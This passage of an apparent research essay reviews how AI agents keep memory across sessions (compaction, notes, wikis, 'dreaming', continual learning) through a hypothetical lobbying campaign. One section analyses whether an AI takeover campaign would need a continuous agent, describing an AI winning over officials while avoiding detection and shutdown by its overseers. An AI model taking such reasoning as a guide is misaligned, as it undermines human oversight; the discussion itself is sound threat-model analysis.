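up to a maximum of 0.99, so that no explanation ever becomes certain. An explanation at 0.5 would rise to 0.7 after evidence of strength 0.4. The system had the best average results on two tests of agent memory, one with long conversations and one with household tasks in a simulated home.

This seems to conflict with Liu's finding that a list of confirmed, excluded and open questions did not help. The results probably differ because everyone can think of the two explanations for a silent server. Beppu and Griffiths' result also assumes that the right hypothesis is on the list from the start. In Liu's harder worlds and in the case of the maps, the difficulty was thinking of the right explanation, and a later instance needs the original evidence to do that.

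### Records too long to read

Liu advises developers to keep the full record outside the working context and give it to whoever writes the next summary. Many current systems don't do this. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), which adapts its method from OpenClaw, each compaction combines the previous summary with the material added since. Despite the name, this ordinary kind of compaction is less like Liu's "compaction relay" than like the relay that lost the most.

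The advice is easy to follow when the record is eight short games, which fit easily in a context window. The port campaign's record is far too long for that by day 100, and Liu did not test writers that have to search a record. The worlds are also much simpler than a campaign. Their rules never change, nobody tries to mislead the player, and the player sees the result of a move at once. Liu doesn't claim that the loss would be the same size in real work. Liu also has not published the code, so other researchers can't yet rerun the experiment.

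Some evidence suggests that agents can use a record they cannot read in full. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code improve a harness, the program around a model that determines what to store, retrieve and show to it. The agent could search the code, scores and detailed logs of all earlier versions. A single trial could produce up to 10 million tokens of logs, and in the most demanding setting the agent opened a median of 82 files before proposing a new version.

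Lee and colleagues also restricted what the agent could see on one text-classification task. The versions it proposed had a median accuracy of 34.6 per cent when it saw only the earlier code and scores, 34.9 per cent when it also had summaries of the logs, and 50.0 per cent when it could search the full logs. The summaries barely helped, presumably because whoever wrote them did not know which details would explain a later failure. However, this task had the shortest logs of the three in the study.

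In other comparisons, the record had a smaller advantage or none. In *From Agent Failures to Text Policies* (2026), a system tried to learn rules for an agent from its past failures. Rules based on step-by-step logs gave a success rate 3.75 percentage points higher than rules based on summaries, but 1.88 points lower than a fixed prompt with no learning. *S3Gym* (2026) had models play several games repeatedly, with either their full history or a summary of it. Summaries did better on average in Tetris and two other games, while the full history did better in Minesweeper, Snake and one other. The study's explanation is that summaries work well when experience can be reduced to a stable rule, and badly when a player has to reconstruct the exact state of the game. The record may therefore only hinder an agent that has already found the rule.

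The agent in *Meta-Harness* also had a score for every earlier version, so it knew which logs to compare. The port campaign has no daily score, but an instance could measure outcomes such as how many days the planning office took to answer each letter. The company could assign one instance solely to look for what distinguishes the letters that got quick replies. Some memory systems already revise notes between sessions, which would be a natural time to do this.

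Such a search will also turn up patterns that mean nothing. If the instance compares a hundred features of the letters at the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, about five will seem to matter by chance alone. The map might seem to matter, along with the day of the week and the length of the greeting. To test the map, the campaign could put one in every other letter for a month and see whether those letters got faster replies.

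## External memory built up over many sessions

If an instance working on the port campaign did find out that maps speed up replies, later instances would benefit only if it stored the finding where they would come across it. Storing one finding is easy. More ambitiously, many sessions could add to, correct and reorganise the same files until they contained much of what a long-serving employee knows. Such an employee knows many facts about the planning office, but also which of them matter, where to look up the rest and how to approach a new kind of case.

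### Four layers and "dreaming"

In *The components of agent memory*, Anthropic divides an agent's memory into four layers. Each layer is normally smaller than the one above it in the table and easier for a new session to use.

| Layer | Contents | How a later session uses it | Example from the port campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Requests, actions and results, uncompressed | Searches them to check what happened | The phone call about the late noise report |
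| Notes | Observations, rules and plans an agent thought worth keeping | Opens the files that look relevant | "She took the report two days late as a favour" |
| Wiki | Pages on particular subjects, with links to one another and to the notes | Follows the links | A page on the case officer, with links to the noise report and the hearing dates |
| Preloaded text | A short text that the system puts into every session's context | Has it from the start, without searching | "Never discuss land prices with the councillors" |

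Agents produce records and notes while they work. Dreaming, the review that Anthropic's system runs between sessions, can change everything in the memory except the records. Instances with no other task compare the notes with the records, correct mistakes, merge duplicates, build the wiki and choose what to preload. Anthropic named the process by analogy with sleep, when the brain replays recent experiences and turns some of them into lasting knowledge. Researchers at the company Letta and the University of California, Berkeley, had already proposed using an agent's idle time to reorganise its context, which they called sleep-time compute.

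An instance may not know there is anything to look for, as when instance 90 refused the case officer's request, but preloaded text still reaches it. However, that text takes up space in every session, and any mistake in it reaches every session too. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the agent also follows long instruction files less reliably than short ones. Much of dreaming therefore consists of keeping this layer short by moving details into other files and leaving a link.

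Anthropic is testing its own product here. Its *Agents that remember* (2026) advertises a London workshop where developers learned to add persistent memory and dreaming to their agents. The company had a commercial reason to choose tasks that suit these features, although it also published several cases in which they added nothing.

### What two models saved in Pokémon Red

In the video game Pokémon Red, the player explores a large map, catches creatures and wins badges by defeating opponents. Anthropic gave Claude models a folder they could read and edit while playing, then compared an older model's folder with a newer model's after about 10,000 steps.

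Claude Sonnet 3.7, the older model, saved almost everything, with a file for each battle, item and character. It had written 413 files in 225 folders, about 978,000 characters of text, and had won one badge. Claude Fable 5 had ten files, about 43,400 characters of text, and had won four badges.

Sonnet 3.7's detailed notes kept going out of date because the game changed, and it spent more and more of its effort on the files. At around 10,000 steps it started a fourth "master" folder. Over the next 17 steps it created six files, deleted nine, and made no moves in the game.

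Fable 5 saved only information the game did not display. The screen shows the player's money and position at every turn, so the agent did not need to store them. It had to work out strategies and tested rules itself, and would lose them unless it wrote them down. One main file held its current goals, a plan for its next big fight and its own rules for using the memory. Other files held routes and advice on how the game works.

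Some of that advice may have been wrong. After seven failed attempts to catch a Magikarp, one of the easiest creatures to catch, Fable 5 changed the timing of its button presses and succeeded immediately. It then wrote a rule to change the timing after any three failures. Catching a creature depends partly on luck, so one success is weak evidence that the timing mattered, but a later session would find the rule among others that had been tested properly.

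The badges don't show how much the notes helped, because Fable 5 is a much stronger model and would probably have played better with any notes. A fairer test would give the same model each folder in turn. Claude Opus 5.5 also kept a small set of notes, which it revised as it played, and finished the game. So a strong player, at least, can finish a long game without a large store of notes.

Fable 5's principle would suit the port campaign. The hearing dates are already in the case file, and a copy of them in a note will be wrong as soon as one changes. A note is more useful for recording that a certain councillor agrees to things just to end a conversation, which isn't in any official document.

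### A wrong note about a building

Later in the game the player has to cross Mount Moon, a cave system with its entrance on the west side and its exit on the east. A wrong step near the entrance drops the player down a one-way ledge, back onto the road they arrived by. Claude was using a nearby building, a Pokémon Center, as a landmark, but wrote in its notes that the building was east of the mountain when it was west.

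When Claude left the building, it concluded that it had passed Mount Moon and marked it as finished. A few steps later it fell down the ledge. Its navigation tool did not show the drop, so Claude decided that it had walked too far west. It fell three times in all and then tried to stop playing. When an automatic message told it to continue, it retreated to an earlier town, and it never reached Cerulean City on the far side of the mountain.

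Anthropic then ran the dreaming process on the folder that contained the mistake. Claude compared the notes with the record of its sessions, found the error and rewrote the note. With the corrected folder, it walked straight back to Mount Moon and reached Cerulean City.

This was one mistake in one game, so it can't show how often dreaming finds errors, but it does illustrate why a separate review can help. During play, Claude had evidence that the note was wrong, but it used the note to interpret that evidence. An instance that rereads the record without having to choose a move can start from what happened and check whether the note fits.

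The form of a note affects how easy it is to check. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an agent that played puzzle games and kept its memory in prose, which it compressed from 2,416 entries to 106. The agent could not test a prose rule by running it against the recorded games. Later versions wrote their rules as short programs, and when a program's output didn't match the record, the agent knew to revise its picture of the game.

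An instance working on the port campaign could do this with the claim that letters with maps get quicker replies, but not with the claim that the lawyers treat a concession as weakness. Somebody would have to reread the letters to judge the second claim, and a copy of the same model might well repeat the original misjudgement.

### Learning a database by using it

Agents without a shared store tend to rediscover the same facts. Dolezal (2026) examined 107 coding sessions on one open-source project in *Turning Coding Sessions Into Shared Agent Memory* and found 68 facts that agents had learned again on different tasks. Agents learned one of these, a step needed before the tests would run, in 59 sessions. Dolezal's company, Dosu, offers shared memory for agents and had saved pages of earlier findings in it. Those pages connected failures with their fixes but also contained wrong file paths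 and a claim that its cited source did not support.

*Continual Learning Bench* (CL-Bench; Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents build on what they learn by acting, across six kinds of work. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews. The tables have uninformative names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share it leaves unused. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change the format of some columns, so part of what the agent has learned becomes false.

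To separate learning from ability, Asawa and colleagues ran each system with and without its earlier experience. They define its gain as

(a − b) / (m − b)

where a is its average score with experience, b its average score without, and m the highest possible score. A gain of 25 per cent means that experience closed a quarter of the distance between the system's own starting level and the maximum.

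They compared a continuous agent with one that relied on notes. The continuous agent kept its whole history in one conversation, as far as the context window allowed. The other rewrote a set of notes as it went and received them at each new step.

| Model | Gain with full history | Gain with notes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% |

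The full history was better for two of the three models, with margins of error between 3 and 9 percentage points. Elaborate memory systems did not beat it either. Mem0, which automatically extracts facts and retrieves the most relevant, matched it with GPT-5.4. ACE gained only 8.6 per cent and cost over three times as much to run. But Claude Code gained 23.9 per cent with Sonnet 4.6, almost as much as the full history, even though it compacts its context automatically.

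Asawa and colleagues often saw agents keep early, mistaken beliefs after feedback had shown that their answers were wrong. The best system hardly improved in three of the six kinds of work, including poker, where agents had to learn how their opponents played. Of all these tests, poker is the closest to the port campaign's problem with the lawyers, so the result is discouraging, though the models date from early 2026 and newer ones may do better.

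Anthropic later ran the database task with newer models. Every question started a new session, and Claude could carry over only a directory of notes, so the sessions formed a chain of handoffs. After each question, Claude learned the right answer and could write a note. With memory, the average score rose from 0.655 to 0.838 for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 0.644 to 0.833 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. If a perfect score is 1, the notes closed just over half the gap to it. The baseline agents had no memory, so the results don't show how notes compare with a full history.

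The notes changed from one model to the next. Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested guesses. Opus 4.7 gathered its notes into one reference document and began to mark which facts it had checked. Most of Opus 5's entries gave a rule and the evidence that it was right, along with earlier answers and warnings about pitfalls.

Guidance helped the older models most. Without it, Sonnet 4.6 opened its memory files before answering in less than half of cases, and its score almost doubled when Anthropic told it to read the files first and test its guesses. Sonnet 5 read its files first nine times in ten without being told to. A rule to record only failures removed most of the benefit that Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 got from having a memory.

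### A wiki of a company's documents

In Pokémon and the database task, the agent had to act to find anything out, whereas Anthropic's wiki experiments concern facts that were already in documents. The largest experiment used the internal archive of Stainless, a software company that Anthropic had bought. The archive held about 350,000 files and 420 million tokens. Claude Opus 5 built a wiki of it over 128 sessions. In each session, Claude continued the work of the previous one, writing pages, merging duplicates and checking claims against the original files. Anthropic then scored Claude's answers to 25 questions by the share of grading criteria they met.

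| What Claude could use | Score |
|---|---|
| Wiki after 2 sessions | 13% |
| Wiki after 128 sessions | 48% |
| Search of the original files | 53% |
| Search and wiki together, at best | 61% |

The improvement from 13 to 48 per cent shows that many short-lived instances can build a useful picture of something too large for any of them to read. Together, the 128 sessions could have read at most 30 per cent of the archive if each filled a million-token context window once. Anthropic compares the early wiki to a new employee and the later one to an experienced colleague. But on these questions, the wiki alone did slightly worse than a newcomer with a search tool.

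The wiki and search worked best together, presumably because the wiki helped show where to search. The advantage over search alone is 8 percentage points, or roughly two questions, so a different set of questions could easily give a different figure. Using both also saved about 20,000 tokens per question. If each of the 128 sessions used a million tokens, it would take 6,400 questions to save as many tokens as were used to build the wiki, though the better answers may still justify building it.

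How much a wiki helps depends on the questions. On 24 questions about company mergers, Claude scored 87 per cent with a wiki and 73 per cent with search alone. More than half of those questions required information from several files, and many also needed arithmetic or judgement. On another legal task, where Claude could often find the answer by searching a single file, the wiki made no clear difference. A wiki can also be longer than its sources. In a third case, Claude turned ten documents totalling 115 kilobytes into a wiki of 68 pages and 203 kilobytes.

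In a simulated company purchase, several agents wrote at the same time to one table of contract terms in a shared wiki, overwrote one another's entries and left terms out. A legal brief based on the wiki covered only 41 of the 57 facts the graders looked for. Claude reviewed the failures and rewrote the instructions for building the wiki, so that a single agent wrote a page for each contract and quoted the terms word for word. The next brief covered more of the facts. The port campaign runs one instance a day and would mostly avoid such collisions, but it should likewise copy promises and deadlines exactly.

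The port campaign's record on day 100 would be about an eighth the size of the Stainless archive. A wiki could help an instance find everything about the boatyard owner across ninety days of letters and calls, but it would help less with things that were never recorded, such as what the owner tells his neighbours.

### Rules that agents stored but did not see

In *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026), agents often stored the right rule but did not receive it when they needed it. The tasks are visual puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one grid of coloured squares into another. An agent meets 25 rules, eight times each, always with a new grid. Each rule appears in short bursts about thirty puzzles apart. The penalty is one point for each wrong answer and each worked example the agent asks for, and 16 points for failing the puzzle. An agent that remembers a rule can therefore answer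 at once with no penalty.

GLM-5.3 Flash, a small Chinese model, wrote down a rule for every type of puzzle. But the harness that managed its memory showed it only six entries per puzzle, and selected them before it had any information about which puzzle was next. The model saw the relevant rule on 40 of the 154 occasions when a puzzle type came back, or 26 per cent. Picking six of the 25 stored rules at random would do about as well.

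After the series, Lenton and colleagues tested the agent on new grids with the same rules. With its memory, the agent used 25 per cent fewer points than it did when the researchers wiped the memory before every puzzle. A much simpler program, which only stored and replayed the worked examples, saved 44 per cent. Three popular harnesses did no better with GPT-6 Luna. One kept an entry for later sessions only if the agent marked it as global, and the agent never did. Another loaded its notes every time, but they contained general advice that made no difference.

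The harnesses worked well once the agents had detailed instructions to write a program for each rule, test it on the examples, save it and reuse it. GLM-5.3 Flash then saved 74 per cent, and GPT-6 Luna between 62 and 72 per cent. These instructions suited the puzzles exactly, whereas the rule to record only failures did not suit the database, so the result doesn't necessarily conflict with Anthropic's advice to leave the details to the model. Stronger models may also need less guidance. Nobody planning a months-long campaign can be sure in advance whether their instructions will suit the task.

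Showing every rule to every session would not have solved the problem. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) reports that a stored rule could improve agents' results when they saw it only on the right kind of task, but worsen their results when they saw it on every task. In the port campaign, a warning about the boatyard owner's temper belongs on the page about him, because if every instance read it at the start of the day, some might become needlessly cautious with everybody.

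Lenton and colleagues also tested whether one model could learn from another's notes. GLM-5.3 Flash played the whole series and left 106 notes and files for Qwen3.5-9B, a weaker model. The notes made no measurable difference except when both models had the detailed instructions, in which case Qwen saved 34 per cent of points. Notes that help the model that wrote them may be of little use to a different model.

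Long-serving employees also get better at new kinds of problem, but none of the memory systems saved a significant number of points on 100 puzzles with rules that the agents had never met. Retraining did, when the researchers adjusted Qwen's weights as it played so that it imitated GLM's replies. The trained model saved 29 per cent on the new puzzles and solved about half of them, compared with a quarter or fewer before training.

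Part of that improvement came from learning to use the harness, which had confused Qwen at first. The method also needs a stronger model as teacher. The models were small, and the puzzles were the easiest of three sets. Leading models may already have the general skill that Qwen gained from training. If so, a campaign would mainly need the facts of its own case, which a store can hold. Lenton works for a company that builds agent systems, though the three harnesses came from outside the company.

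### Ways of working that nobody wrote down

People who work beside an experienced colleague pick up habits that neither of them mentions. A successor agent that reads full transcripts might do the same. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, tested this by changing the model partway through a series of connected tasks, such as buying several products that had to fit together and stay within a budget, and giving the new model the old one's history.

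The new model also took on many of the old model's habits. Qwen3.5-27B, the stronger of two related models, normally mentions the budget and checks its work more often than Qwen3.5-4B. After reading the smaller model's transcripts, it did both almost as rarely as the smaller model. When the smaller model was given the larger one's transcripts, it copied the larger model's detailed product searches and bought the right item in a case where it had failed with its own history.

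A better history could also help just because it contains more correct purchases. Choi and colleagues therefore looked separately at cases where both histories showed successes and failures on exactly the same earlier tasks. The effect was smaller, but models still did better after a stronger predecessor and worse after a weaker one.

They then compared full transcripts with two shorter versions. The table gives the average percentage of the remaining tasks that the new model completed.

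| Change of model | Full transcripts | Transcripts without reasoning | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B to Qwen3.5-4B | 28.6 | 12.5 | 14.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash to Qwen3.5-4B | 28.2 | 15.1 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B to Qwen3.5-27B | 23.7 | 25.3 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B to DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 38.6 | 38.2 | 43.8 |

Summaries passed on far fewer habits. This hurt the weak model when it took over from a strong one, but helped the strong models when they took over from a weak one. Some of the harm may have come from losing facts about the task instead, since the experiment can't separate the two effects.

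Removing only the reasoning halved the weak model's results, whereas Liu's successors, working from records that contained no reasoning, did as well as a continuous agent. One likely explanation is that Liu's successors were copies of the same model and would have reasoned the same way without being shown how.

That also limits how far the experiment applies to the port campaign. Most of the habits Choi and colleagues measured are general, such as checking one's work, and a copy already has them. A campaign's agents need habits that formed in response to one office. Transcripts could carry those too, much as visitors to a laser laboratory copied a metal frame without knowing why it mattered, but nobody has tested this. The effect was also weaker in a web search task with long documents, where compaction had shortened some of the history. By day 100, an instance can load only a few days of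 the campaign's transcripts, so it would mostly see recent habits.

Suppose the developer releases a stronger model on day 110 and the port company switches to it. Choi and colleagues found that the best approach over repeated model changes was generally to summarise the weaker model's transcripts and leave the stronger model's unchanged. The new model should therefore start from a summary of the first 109 days, which would make it less likely to copy its predecessors' careless habits. But if the earlier instances were still enclosing a map with every letter, and none of them knew why it helped, the summary would probably leave out the map too.

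## Whether a months-long campaign needs one continuous agent

If any summary may drop something like the maps, an obvious remedy is an agent that never hands its work over. The argument that long campaigns need such an agent has three premises:

1. **Accumulation.** Some large undertakings, including some AI takeovers, depend on knowledge of particular people, opponents and customs that takes months to gather.
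2. **Text.** That knowledge does not pass through text.
3. **No other channel.** A short-lived instance can leave its successor nothing but text.

If all three hold, only an agent that is present throughout can finish such a campaign. That would reassure people who worry about AI takeover, because today's models run in sessions. A takeover that needed a year of patient dealings with people would have to wait until someone built an agent that could run continuously for a year.

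### Organisations that outlast their staff

The accumulation premise is plausible for a takeover that works through people. An AI that tried to gain power by winning over officials would need to know which of them trusted it, what it had told each one, and how its overseers reacted to small irregularities. It could not safely learn this by trial and error, since one serious mistake might get it shut down.

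Other takeover scenarios need much less. An AI that could cripple its opponents' computers in a weekend would have little time to use notes on their personalities. And if people hand authority to AI systems bit by bit because the systems do good work, nobody has to run a campaign. *AI 2027* (2025), a well-known scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, involves long-running plans, but its AIs don't depend on notes because their developer updates their weights every day and later gives them a memory that is not in words.

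The usual objection to the premise is that armies, churches and space agencies pursue aims for decades although everyone in them eventually leaves. Soviet intelligence is a closer parallel to a hostile campaign, because it maintained secret relationships against an active opponent. Christopher Andrew and Vasili Mitrokhin's *The Mitrokhin Archive* (1999) describes how it recruited Kim Philby and four others from Cambridge University in the 1930s, then recalled or shot many of the officers who knew them. In 1939 its officer in London had to ask Moscow for guidance on Philby, whom he knew only in general terms. In 1943 analysts in Moscow, working from the files, decided that the five were probably double agents, partly because they had not named any British spies in the Soviet Union. The five still went on supplying secrets, and the network lasted until 1951.

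So an undertaking can survive a severe loss of situational knowledge. It helped that the five stayed after their handlers left and wanted the relationship to continue. The port's case officer also remembers her dealings with the campaign, but she has no reason to repair its mistakes.

Most organisations also keep people who were there earlier, and AI instances have no equivalent. If an organisation loses a fifth of its staff each year, about 86 per cent of those present at the start of a 36-week campaign are still there at the end, and newcomers can ask them questions. The port campaign replaces every instance every night. Even the American units that rotated through Afghanistan had months to learn a district. The survival of old institutions is therefore weaker evidence about AI instances than it seems.

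The meaning of "depend" also matters a great deal. Most of the evidence on lost local knowledge shows work that takes longer or goes worse, as it did for METR's outside contractors. A campaign can often tolerate that. It can also compensate by using a more capable model. In Liu's hidden-rule worlds, a chain of GPT-6 Astra instances that passed on short notes did better than a continuous agent running the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. But a more capable model may not be able to regain an official's trust or undo the leak of a secret. The accumulation premise is most convincing for campaigns that would fail after one such loss.

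### Patel's saxophone pupils

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues against relying on notes. He says people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise. Users can keep rewriting a language model's instructions, but in Patel's experience this produces nothing like the improvement of a human employee.

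He asks the reader to imagine teaching the saxophone through a series of pupils who each get one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the pupil away and writes detailed instructions about what went wrong. The next pupil reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. No pupil will learn the instrument this way, however much the teacher refines the instructions.

The comparison is not very close. Playing the saxophone is a bodily skill, the kind Collins calls somatic, and a model that writes letters has no body to train. Patel's pupils are also beginners, whereas a new instance already drafts as well as its predecessor did.

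Patel's experience with his own podcast is better evidence. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get models to help with it. When he wrote an essay with one, its early suggestions were bad, so he rewrote the paragraphs himself and showed it the results. After about four paragraphs it began to make good suggestions, but it lost that grasp of his taste when the session ended. The loss is real, but the model had learned his taste entirely from the text of his rewritten paragraphs, so a new instance given the same paragraphs should do about as well.

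He also found that Claude Code would often undo an optimisation they had worked out together, because the compaction summary left out the reason for it. This is the same failure as the missing story about the boatyard owner's father, and a sentence giving the reason would have prevented it.

Notes are harder to rely on for work like that of Patel's human editors. Over time they noticed many small things about what the audience liked and what excited him, without being given a list. Much software work is already text, but in other fields Patel doubted that a text summary could reliably hold this kind of experience. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as easily as a person. His test was whether an AI video editor, after six months, would understand his preferences and audience as well as a human editor would.

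Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher whom Patel had interviewed, disagreed. He expected companies to automate white-collar work within five years even if AI progress stalled, because data on those jobs is easy to collect. His argument depends on training a model for the job beforehand. That works better for jobs that thousands of people do in much the same way, such as bookkeeping, than for the work of one planning office, because there is no data on that office until the campaign begins.

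Miessler, in *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*, blames inexperience instead. He calls the problems Patel describes "limitations that only exist for people who aren't fully using the tech", and thinks a hundred hours of tinkering is too little to judge by. An optimist like him would expect a long context window, well-kept files and good search to be enough.

Later experiments support the optimists' view about facts, but Patel's about judgement. Claude's company wiki and database notes were useful for storing facts, but in tests by Asawa and colleagues, even the best system hardly improved at reading its poker opponents. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including newer ones, on tasks from Epoch AI, the research group where Hong works. None met the group's standard for its staff. Missing context may be one reason, but a model can also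 fail these tasks through poor judgement or carelessness.

### Two meanings of "text"

The premises about text are both plausible, but only because "text" changes its meaning between them.

If "text" means a short note, it often does leave out what a successor needs, as the chains in Liu's experiment showed. But the note is not the only channel, because a successor can also consult the record. If "text" includes the record, then it is roughly the only channel in today's systems, but it doesn't leave out what a successor needs, because Liu's fresh agents did as well as the original one when they had the full record.

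The length of the record is as much a problem for one continuous agent as for a chain of agents. By day 100 the record is too long to load, and any selection from it will lose something. An agent that ran for all 180 days of the port campaign would fill its million-token window after about two busy days, and from then on it would also depend on summaries and files. Liu's single agent did better than the chains because eight short games fitted in its window.

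The important factor is therefore how much of the relevant record an instance can load before it acts, which depends on how the campaign divides its work. The port company gives each instance everything that happens in one day. It could instead assign all dealings with one person to one thread. If the campaign and the case officer exchange ten messages a week of about 500 tokens each, their correspondence over 36 weeks totals 180,000 tokens, less than a fifth of the context window. An instance could read all of it before answering her request to delay the hearing, and would see that she had once accepted a noise report late.

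OpenAI similarly advises keeping a "durable thread" for an important stream of work. This would work less well for the lawyers, whose document requests might involve thousands of pages. An agent working in one thread would also miss connections to others, such as how much the lawyers' habits were trying the officer's patience.

Overlapping instances help mainly with recent events. If each instance lasts two days and the company starts a new one every morning, one running instance always worked the previous day and can warn the newcomer about that day's disastrous offer to the boatyard owner. But later in the campaign, neither instance will have worked on day 40. Loading the record of day 40 into a fresh instance makes those older events available, provided somebody realises that day 40 is the day to ask about.

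### Learning in the weights

In continual learning, a model keeps updating its weights as it works. This would give instances a channel other than text, so the third premise would be false.

In December 2025, Patel predicted that AI companies would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026. He thought this would be real progress, but that human-level learning might take another five to ten years. He compared it to learning from examples in the prompt, which GPT-3 could already do and which companies were still improving years later. He therefore did not expect the first company that made progress to pull far ahead of the others. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, was about as cautious. Willison (2025) notes in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that Karpathy had in mind an agent that could do the work of an employee or intern, and thought that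 would take about ten years.

The 2026 products only partly fit Patel's prediction. Anthropic's dreaming improves an agent between sessions, but it does this by rewriting files, and OpenAI's memories for Codex are also stored text. Changing the model's weights is still mostly limited to research. The puzzle experiment by Lenton and colleagues gives a reason to change them, but their method needed a stronger model as a teacher. A campaign that already uses the best model available would not have one.

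Retraining seems better suited to teaching habits than to recording single events. A model usually needs many examples to learn something reliably in training, and the case officer did her favour only once. Mistakes would also be harder to correct. If an instance writes that the lawyers always send late requests, a later instance can check the dates and delete the line. If the model had learned the same belief in training, there would be no line to delete and no list of the letters it was based on. A developer would also need separate weights for each campaign to avoid the risk of leaking one client's secrets to another.

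Even perfect continual learning would not be a reason to use one continuous agent, because it would matter less which instance did the work. If a model had learned from the first 99 days, a new instance could take over on day 100, or fifty could run at once, and each would have that knowledge. Patel makes a similar point about the whole economy, where copies of a model, unlike people, could combine what each had learned in a different job.

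### Projects made of many sessions

Some AI projects have already gone through more sessions than the port campaign would in 180 days. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler from scratch. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions, cost $20,000 in computing, and produced 100,000 lines of code that could build the Linux kernel for three processor families. Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) reports that the work took two weeks. If the agents shared the sessions evenly, each went through about 125, or one every two and three-quarter hours. Each new session began with an empty context and used the code and earlier sessions' progress files to work out the state of the project.

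The compiler could not produce the 16-bit code that some computers need to start Linux, and Carlini failed to fix this. Towards the end, new features and repairs often broke things that had worked. Naur would have expected this of a program whose authors kept disappearing, though the model may also just have reached the limit of its ability. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler Clang, was generally impressed and thought it a competent textbook implementation.

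A chain of more than a hundred sessions can therefore finish a large job, at least when each session can check the state of the work by running tests. In this case, the rules of the C language were also public, nobody outside the project remembered promises made by earlier sessions, and nobody changed the Linux kernel to defeat the compiler.

Anthropic's shop trials are closer to the port campaign, because the agent dealt with the same people for weeks. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a trial in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Willison's *Project Vend* lists a notes tool among the agent's equipment, which it needed because the shop's full history would not have fitted in its context window. The shop lost money. Employees talked the agent into giving discounts and selling tungsten cubes for a small fraction of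 their cost. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the staff discount, the agent announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

In the second phase, newer models ran shops in San Francisco, New York and London over several months. The Decoder reports that the business became profitable and that weeks of losses were largely over. The agent now had customer records and an AI manager called Seymour Cash. Anthropic also made it follow set procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before answering a request, and compared such procedures to institutional memory. Because the models, tools and procedures all changed, we can't tell from the improvement how much the better records contributed. The agents were also still easy to talk into bad decisions, and employees once nearly got them to agree to an onion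 contract that would have broken a 1958 US law.

| Project | Length | Scale | Reported problems | People with long memories, or an opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | Two weeks | Nearly 2,000 sessions | Missing 16-bit code, repairs that broke other features | None |
| OpenAI's product written by Codex | Five months | About 1,500 merged changes | Agents copied bad patterns | The engineers, who stayed throughout |
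| Anthropic's shop, first phase | About a month | One office | Losses, repeated mistakes | Regular customers, some of whom tried to exploit it |
| Anthropic's shop, second phase | Several months | Three cities | Still too trusting | The same kind of customers |

Only the shops involved anything like an opponent, and the customers who played that role were mild. They worked for the company that ran the experiment, and many of them tested the agent for fun. An opposing legal team paid to win would study the agent's weaknesses for months without revealing them.

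### What task lengths measure

METR's time horizon, a widely cited measure of how long a task AI can complete, seems at first to bear directly on whether agents can manage a campaign. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it by the time a skilled person would take. METR gives an agent many tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve can be written as

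p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a person needs and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The agent succeeds half the time when t equals h, so h is its 50 per cent time horizon.

GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In May, METR began warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

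*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's results on a new set of tasks, some of them much longer and more open-ended than earlier ones. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the figures for how long METR's new tasks take people are estimates.

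The port campaign lasts 36 working weeks. At that rate, models would need a little over five more doublings, which would take about 19 months, until the middle of 2028. There is some reason to distrust this extrapolation. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that those between 2 and 30 minutes long were all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

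Even if the forecast is right, a model with a 36-week horizon might not be able to run the port campaign. The horizon measures how hard a task is, and METR notes that agents usually work several times faster than people, so an agent that finishes a week's work in a few hours may never have to hand anything over. METR's tasks also leave out the kind of knowledge that a campaign accumulates. METR designs them to need no background, so that they are fair to both the agents and the people who set the human times. It compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelance contractor could do in two hours, and says that someone who already knew the project would be faster.

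Time horizons do give some evidence about accumulation within a single job. METR's typical long task is more like repairing a complicated system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. An agent that succeeds at a long task has built up and used knowledge of one particular case, though the case involves no people with memories of their own.

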